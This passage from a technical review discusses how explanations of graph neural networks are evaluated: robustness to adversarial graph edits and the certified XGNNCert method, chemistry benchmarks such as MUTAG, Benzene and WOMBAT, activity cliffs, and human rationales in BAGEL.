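The most important comparison is with the random explainer in the last row. It ignores the graph's content and has no stability to lose, yet its accuracy on Syn2 fell by the same proportion as that of most real explainers. The edits evidently made the planted answer harder to find, probably because every method returns the top quarter of the edges, so adding edges enlarges the explanation but not the planted answer. GXAttack also has no rule against deleting planted edges. On Syn3, the accuracy of most explainers fell further than that of the random one, which is better evidence of fragility.

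The model's evidence can also change without changing the label. For nodes on Syn2 with an original confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the attack changed the predicted class's probability by 0.35 on average. With two classes, this probability can fall by at most 0.1 if the label stays the same, so the model must have become more certain about most of these nodes. A faithful explanation should reflect whatever caused the increase.

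The evidence is most convincing for nodes the model classified with a confidence of at least 0.9. Their predicted probability changed by only 0.003 on average, but PGExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.38 after about four edits. The larger graph may again account for part of this fall, but such a small change in the model's output is little reason for the explanation to change.

The results also depend on the measure used. After GXAttack, PGExplainer's edge scores on Syn2 had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original scores, which looks stable, but the accuracy of the explanations had fallen by more than 40%. Random edits to the graph lowered the similarity further, to 0.95, without making the explanations noticeably less accurate.

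### A guarantee against any small edit

Li and colleagues responded to these attacks with XGNNCert, which they describe as the first explainable GNN with provable robustness to edits of the graph. For a given graph, it certifies a number of edits $M$ and a number of edges $\lambda$. It guarantees with certainty, not just high probability, that the prediction stays the same and at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ edges in the original explanation remain in the new one, whatever $M$ edges an adversary adds or deletes.

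XGNNCert relies on voting over subgraphs. A fixed hash function assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups, 70 by default. XGNNCert then builds one subgraph per group. Each subgraph contains the real edges from its own group, plus every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not those edges exist in the real graph. Because the added edges don't depend on the input graph, changing one real edge can alter only one subgraph.

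The GNN classifies each subgraph, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. If it classifies 45 subgraphs as "toxic" and 25 as "not toxic", changing one subgraph can move one vote and reduce the lead by two. After nine such changes, "toxic" still leads by at least 36 to 34, so the prediction stays the same.

The explanation works similarly. An edge gets a vote from each subgraph that supports the winning class and in which the explainer puts the edge in the top 30%. The $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation. To leave fewer than $\lambda$ of them, an adversary must push at least $k-\lambda+1$ other edges past the one in place $\lambda$. The explanation is therefore safe against $M$ edits if

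$$n_{\lambda}-n_{\text{rival}}>2M$$

where $n_\lambda$ is the number of votes for the explanation edge in place $\lambda$ and $n_{\text{rival}}$ is the number for the rival in place $k-\lambda+1$ (the exact formula also handles ties). Rivals include missing edges that the adversary could add. With $k=6$ and $\lambda=2$, suppose the second explanation edge has 18 votes and the fifth rival has 7. The lead of 11 permits five edits. The certificate takes the smaller of the two limits, five here.

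On SG+House, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two explanation edges would remain after an average of 6.2 arbitrary edits. The house has six edges, so this guarantee covers a third of the explanation. Two random choices of six edges from a graph of average size share 2.3 edges on average, but this overlap is not guaranteed. Li and colleagues describe the two remaining edges as part of the correct answer, but the theorem assumes that the explanation was correct to begin with. With the default settings, 73% of the selected edges on this dataset were correct before any attack.

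XGNNCert replaced between 0% and 7% of the edges in its explanations when the practical attack from its developers' earlier study made two edits to the graph. V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee, replaced between 48% and 84%.

### The price of the guarantee

XGNNCert runs the explainer once per subgraph, so it takes about 70 times as much computation, although the runs can be done in parallel. The extra memory grows with the square of the number of nodes. The method covers only graph classification so far, and its results can depend on how the nodes are numbered.

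It also reduces accuracy. With PGExplainer and 70 subgraphs, the share of correct edges fell from 74% to 73% on SG+House, from 55% to 47% on Benzene and from 53% to 37% on Fluoride-Carbonyl. The GCN's classification accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 3.5 percentage points across the five datasets. Using more subgraphs usually strengthens the guarantee, but it can make the explanations less accurate.

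XGNNCert also changes the model. A GNN trained only on ordinary graphs misclassified between 35% and 65% of the artificial subgraphs when XGNNCert used 30 of them, so Li and colleagues train the GNN on these subgraphs as well. The final prediction comes from a vote. A bank that wanted certified explanations from XGNNCert for a model it already has would need to change how that model makes decisions.

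### Stable for the wrong reason

A stability certificate limits how much an explanation can change, but does not show that the explanation was right about the model. An explainer that always returns the same edge would get a perfect certificate, as long as an adversary could not delete that edge or change the prediction. A certificate can also favour the wrong behaviour, because a faithful explanation must change when the model switches to other evidence, and the certificate limits that change.

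XGNNCert's construction makes this a practical concern. An average SG+House graph has about 16 edges, each in one group, so at most 16 of the 70 subgraphs can contain a real edge from their own group. The other 54 consist entirely of edges that XGNNCert would add to any graph with the same nodes. Their votes depend on the nodes' features, number and numbering, but not on how the real graph connects them.

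The same applies to Benzene, where a typical molecule has 22 bonds and at least 48 of the 70 subgraphs contain no information about the bonds. The vote still classified 72% of the molecules correctly, and renumbering the atoms at random barely changed this. The model may therefore get much of its accuracy from which atoms a molecule contains. A vote that hardly depends on the bonds is robust to changes in them, but an explanation made of bonds then explains the prediction poorly.

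A simple experiment could show how serious this is by keeping each molecule's atoms, replacing all its bonds with random ones, and counting how many of the 70 label votes change. If most votes stay the same, the certified bonds cannot be the main reason for the prediction.

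## Molecules and other data whose answer people know

Researchers mostly use chemical data to check explanations of real graphs against a known answer, because chemists can often name the atoms responsible for a property. Some answers follow from the property's definition. For example, if the property is containing a benzene ring, the answer is the six carbon atoms that form the ring. Other answers come from experiments that show which groups of atoms make a compound toxic or which atoms touch a protein.

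### The nitro and amine groups in MUTAG

The best-known case is MUTAG. Its usual ground truth is the nitro group, and often also the amine group, a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens. Chemists linked these groups to mutations without using GNNs, so researchers didn't have to insert the answer into the data, and an explanation that highlights a nitro group seems to reflect real chemistry.

The connection with the labels is loose, however. Two datasets are called MUTAG, and the smaller one, with 188 molecules, comes from a 1991 study of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds. If all the molecules have a nitro group, a GNN can't use its presence to decide which of them are mutagenic. The study's title mentions two other factors, the energies of the molecules' electron orbitals and hydrophobicity (the tendency to avoid water). The amine group also occurs in harmless molecules, including most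 amino acids. It is more likely to indicate mutagenicity when attached to an aromatic ring, but an explanation that includes the ring scores lower if the ground truth covers only the amine.

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) conclude in *B-XAIC Dataset* that no one can be certain of MUTAG's ground truth. The 85% accuracy after randomly deleting half the edges suggests that a model can also do well on this dataset using evidence other than that ground truth.

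Scores against the expected answer are correspondingly poor. In *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, random explanations of MUTAG molecules had an accuracy of 0.044, where 1 is a perfect match. Five of the eight explainers scored lower, and only Grad-CAM, at 0.085, was clearly better.

### What a match or a mismatch can show

Comparing an explanation with known chemistry tests two things at once, whether the model learned the right chemistry and whether the explainer correctly identified what the model relied on, so it is hard to draw a conclusion about either alone. Suppose a molecule is mutagenic because of its nitro group, and a GNN correctly predicts that it is mutagenic. If the explanation doesn't highlight the nitro group, the GNN may have relied on something else, or the explainer may have misidentified what the GNN relied on.

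| The model relies on | The explainer highlights | Agrees with chemistry? | Right about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | Nitro group | Yes | Yes |
| Nitro group | Carbon ring | No | No |
| Carbon ring | Carbon ring | No | Yes |
| Carbon ring | Nitro group | Yes | No |

The evaluator sees only which atoms the explainer highlights. If it highlights the carbon ring, the score is equally bad whether the explainer failed or the model learned the wrong thing. If it highlights the nitro group, the model and the explainer may both be right or both be wrong. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator needs separate evidence about the model, for example from replacing the nitro group and checking whether the prediction changes.

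In the Benzene dataset, the label depends on whether a molecule has a benzene ring. In the same study, SubgraphX matched the ring best, with an accuracy of 0.371 against 0.108 for a random explanation, but its unfaithfulness was 0.513, the same as the random explanation's. Integrated Gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness, 0.182, but an accuracy of only 0.044. The scores alone can't show whether the two measures disagree because the model did not rely on the whole ring or because the unfaithfulness score was inaccurate on unfamiliar graphs.

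### Data that force a model to use the right groups

In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) reduced this ambiguity through the design of their data. They labelled real molecules by rules such as "contains both fluoride and a carbonyl group" (a carbon atom with a double bond to an oxygen). The dataset for this rule has equal numbers of molecules with both groups, with only fluoride, with only a carbonyl group, and with neither. A model that detects only fluoride is right for 75% of the molecules. They tried 195 model configurations for each combination and kept the best tenth, all of which exceeded 95%. These models must have used both groups, though perhaps not every atom in them.

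One study tested gradient methods, attention weights and class activation mapping (CAM) on four architectures. CAM multiplies each node's final numbers by the weights of the output layer to get that node's contribution to the class score. It requires a model that adds up or averages the nodes' final numbers before it predicts. CAM and Integrated Gradients matched the expected atoms best, while attention weights did poorly. Explanations of GCNs matched better than those of the other architectures.

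One of their experiments comes closer to testing faithfulness. They shuffled a growing share of the training labels, which made the models worse, and computed the rank correlation between each model's performance and the accuracy of its explanations. An explainer that highlights benzene rings regardless of what the model has learned gets a correlation near zero. CAM had the highest correlations overall.

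In another experiment, the label depended on one group, P, but a growing share of the training molecules with P also contained a second group, Q. In the example shown, a GCN became worse at recognising P in molecules without Q, so it had come to rely on Q. CAM then highlighted P and Q together more accurately. Across several choices of P and Q, CAM and Integrated Gradients followed such changes most consistently. A developer looking for a spurious correlation needs this ability, but the explanations were scored on how well they highlighted both groups. If a model relied on Q alone, a faithful explanation would leave out P and score lower.

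They also noticed that explanations matched the expected atoms less well late in training, even when the model's predictions on new molecules did not get worse. The explainer stayed the same, so the model must have changed in some way that its accuracy did not reveal.

### What to highlight when the pattern is absent

Proszewska and colleagues extended rule-based testing to 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. Three tasks are to determine whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen. Two others involve larger patterns: indole, which is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring, and PAINS, 480 patterns that chemists listed because compounds containing them often give false positives in laboratory screens. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings, and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

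They scored molecules with and without the pattern separately. For molecules with the pattern, the score is the AUC against the pattern's atoms. In molecules without it, no atom should stand out, so an explanation passes if none of its scores is an outlier. An outlier is a score that lies outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). The table shows average results for the atoms in a GIN's explanations. The last row is calculated for scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

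| Explainer | Pattern absent: share that pass | Pattern present: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PGM-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Saliency | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Random scores | about 1 | 0.50 |

Gradient methods found patterns well but often highlighted atoms in molecules that had no pattern. Proszewska and colleagues explain that the model's output is still more sensitive to some atoms than others even when none is relevant.

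The test for absent patterns is weak because random scores pass it. The middle half of these scores runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, so an outlier would have to be below −0.5 or above 1.5, which is impossible. A chemist would still see some atoms with scores near 1 and others near 0. Averaging the two columns gives random scores 0.75, higher than 11 of the 14 explainers that Proszewska and colleagues tested on atoms. They warn that the average can hide a weakness, and they report the columns separately.

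Their evidence that the models used the right atoms is better than in most studies. They replaced the pattern's atoms with carbon and kept the original labels. The GIN's F1 score fell from above 99% to below 1% for boron, phosphorus and halogens, and from 99% to 9% for indole. On PAINS it fell only from 94% to 40%, so that model apparently used other evidence as well. Eight of indole's nine ring atoms are already carbon, so the indole test replaced only the nitrogen and doesn't show which of the eight carbons the model needed. If a model recognised indole from five of the nine atoms, an explanation that marked exactly those five would have an AUC of 0.78.

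The architecture matters here too. On indole, the GIN had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 98%, compared with 84% for the GCN and 67% for the GAT. Across models, explanation quality correlated with prediction quality at 0.80 on this task and 0.93 on counting rings. A poor explanation of the GAT may therefore come from a weakness in the GAT rather than in the explainer. When Proszewska and colleagues scored only explanations of the GIN's correct predictions on its two hardest tasks, the results barely changed, with one exception, so wrong predictions do not account for the explainers' errors there.

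### Models whose rule is known

*WOMBAT* provides 14 white-box GNNs with weights set by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern. Tests on millions of molecules found no errors. This removes the remaining doubt about the model, so an error in an explanation must come from the explainer.

Even Integrated Gradients, which scored well on these models, made mistakes. In one molecule, it gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more credit than an amine group that belonged to it, although the carbon had no effect on the output. A small model shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be 1 if the pattern is present and $b$ be 1 if an extra carbon is present, and let the output be

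$$f(a,b)=\min\big(1,\ a(1+b)\big)$$

For real molecules, where $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, the output always equals $a$, so the carbon never matters. But Integrated Gradients follows a path on which both values rise together from 0 to 1, passing through partial atoms that no real molecule contains. The output reaches its cap when both values are about 0.62. Before that point, a larger $b$ raises the output for these partial atoms, and adding up the effects wrongly gives the carbon a score of 0.19 and the pattern 0.81.

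An explainer's performance also depends on how the model computes its answer. *WOMBAT* gives its models two alternative readouts, which produce the same classifications. Saliency and Input×Gradient did well with one readout and very poorly with the other. These results from hand-set weights show that an explainer can fail even when the model is right, but *WOMBAT* stresses that they do not show how often this happens with trained GNNs. *WOMBAT* also leaves out patterns with rings, so benzene and indole are not among its 14 patterns.

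### Toxic groups found by experiment

When a rule sets the labels, such as whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, the correct explanation is certain, but chemists rarely need a GNN for such tasks. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021) added tasks with measured labels. One has 6,506 compounds with laboratory results on mutagenicity, and uses 46 known toxic groups as the correct explanations. Another has 587 compounds with labels for liver toxicity and uses 12 such groups. They tested CAM, gradient methods, attention weights and a subgraph search on four architectures, including GAT and GraphSAGE.

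Their results for liver toxicity show why good agreement with experts can mislead. The accuracy of the explanations ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, which they take as a sign that the models had detected the relationship between structure and toxicity. But the models assigned only 38% to 43% of the compounds to the correct class out of three. Always guessing the largest class, which contains 39% of all compounds, would do about as well. The models may have responded to the toxic groups without learning how these relate to the label, or the explainers may have highlighted the groups for some other reason. Either way, the agreement does not show that the models learned to predict liver toxicity.

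Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did best overall in this study, while Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found Input×Gradient much weaker than CAM. Both studies included a benzene task, so the type of data alone can't explain the difference. They used partly different architectures, which may explain it.

Rao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) extended the work under the same title, using two synthetic and three experimental datasets, six explainers and four GNNs. They also compared the explainers with seven medicinal chemists with different levels of experience. They conclude that explainers can give chemists reliable and informative answers about key substructures. Adding these substructures to classical molecular fingerprints, which are lists of the fragments in a molecule, improved predictions. This is good evidence that the substructures carry information about the property, but weaker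 evidence that the GNN used them, for the same reason that retraining can't show what the original model relied on.

The three-dimensional structure of a drug bound to its target is another source of experimental answers. Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, applied four explainers to GNNs that predict which drugs bind to which proteins. The explainers agreed only modestly. For the kinase family of proteins, up to 76% of the atoms on which they did agree lay within 2 ångströms of the binding pocket. This figure needs a baseline, because many atoms in a bound drug are close to the protein anyway. Mahindran and colleagues do report that the selected atoms were highly enriched for contact with the pocket.

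### Activity cliffs

Two nearly identical molecules sometimes differ sharply in potency, which chemists call an activity cliff. Such pairs are attractive for testing explainers because the few atoms that differ must account for the change. In 2021, Rao, Zheng and Yang collected pairs whose potencies differed by more than a factor of 100, placed them all in the test set, and took the atoms that differ as the expected answer.

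Recent studies construct the pairs in different ways. *Multi-scale Graph Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) requires a similarity of at least 0.9 on any one of three measures. It then measures its model's attention to the atoms that the two molecules do not share. If the software cannot align the molecules, it counts every atom as different, which makes the pair useless for judging an explanation. The model is trained to predict the next token in a sequence, so the test does not evaluate a GNN explainer. *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* accepts pairs with a similarity of only 0.5. It uses 300 cliffs, 100 from each of three classes of antibiotics, to test whether explanations respond to a molecule's context. Its other three criteria are whether explanations identify known drug scaffolds, agree with the predictions and stay consistent across training conditions.

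A correct explanation of one molecule's prediction can get a low score if it is judged by whether it highlights the atoms that differ between that molecule and another. Suppose a model predicts potency by adding up contributions from six atoms, on a scale where each unit is a tenfold change. Two molecules share five atoms, which contribute 1.2 each. The sixth atom contributes 1 in one molecule and −1 in the other, so the predictions are 7 and 5, a hundredfold difference. The correct explanation for the more potent molecule ranks the sixth atom last, although that atom accounts for the whole difference. An evaluator should instead subtract the less potent molecule's explanation from the more potent one's, which leaves 0 for each shared atom and 2 for the sixth.

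Even this requires a model that predicts the cliff, and many GNNs don't. *GraphCliff* (Kim and Kang, 2025) found that ordinary GNNs represent such pairs almost identically. In the 2021 study by Rao, Zheng and Yang, the typical error on one cliff task was at least 1.23 log units, or a factor of 17, and the models' AUC on the other was 0.56 to 0.62, not far above chance. If a model predicts the same potency for both molecules, there is no difference to explain, and a faithful explainer may give the differing atoms no credit. Evaluators should therefore score only the pairs for which the model predicts a clear difference in the right direction. *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks* (Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna, 2023) changed how the model is trained instead of changing the explainer, which makes sense if the model is the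 main problem.

### Human rationales for film reviews

Outside chemistry, the known answer has to come from human judgement. *BAGEL* uses film reviews in which people marked the words that justify a positive or negative verdict, an average of about 165 words per review. It turns each review into a graph of words, trains four kinds of GNN to predict the verdict, and compares the explanations with the marked words.

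The next table shows results for the GCN. The last two columns correspond to Fid- (lower is better) and Fid+ (higher is better).

| Explainer | Match with human words (F1) | Fall when kept alone | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Gradient | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

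The two explainers that agreed best with people did worst on both deletion tests. CAM with a GCN is also the combination that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommended based on their tests with molecules. The deletion tests have the usual problem of giving the model unfamiliar graphs, but nothing in the table suggests that agreement with people is evidence of faithfulness.

The ranking also depends on the measure of agreement. By the area under the precision–recall curve, Grad-CAM was the best explainer, with 0.67 for all four models. The identical values are suspicious. A common way of calculating this area would also return 0.67 if people marked about a third of the words and an explainer gave every word the same score. It is unclear whether this happened, but checking for tied scores would settle it.

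*BAGEL* acknowledges that its plausibility score can't show whether a poor match comes from the model or the explainer. Another of its tests separates the two better. It takes papers in a citation network that a GNN misclassified, connects each to ten papers of the correct class, and retrains the model. If the model now classifies a paper correctly, the new edges probably caused the change, so an explanation should include the ten added neighbours. On Cora, the 20 highest-ranked nodes in GNNExplainer's explanations of a GCN contained 84% of the added neighbours, compared with 46% for plain gradients and 32% for Integrated Gradients. This is one of GNNExplainer's better results. However, ten new neighbours are a strong signal, and the model may not need all of them.

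### Whether explanations help people decide

An explanation can match expert knowledge and still be useless to the expert. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that chemists reason about functional groups, rings and side chains, while most explainers score single atoms and bonds.

*Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) asked fifteen medicinal chemists 24 questions, such as which atoms make a molecule poorly soluble. The chemists answered by choosing among explanations shown in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They significantly preferred the explanations of models trained with two additional constraints. The blind design makes this a sound test of preference, but chemists will tend to prefer an explanation that confirms what they already believe, and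 such an explanation may be wrong about the model.

Neither this survey nor the comparison with seven chemists measured whether explanations improved anyone's decisions. To measure this, researchers could ask three groups of chemists to choose compounds for synthesis. One group would see only the GNN's predictions, another would see the predictions with explanations, and the third would see the predictions with random explanations of the same size. Laboratory results would show which group chose best. The test should include predictions that the GNN gets wrong, because an explanation does harm if it makes a chemist trust a wrong prediction.
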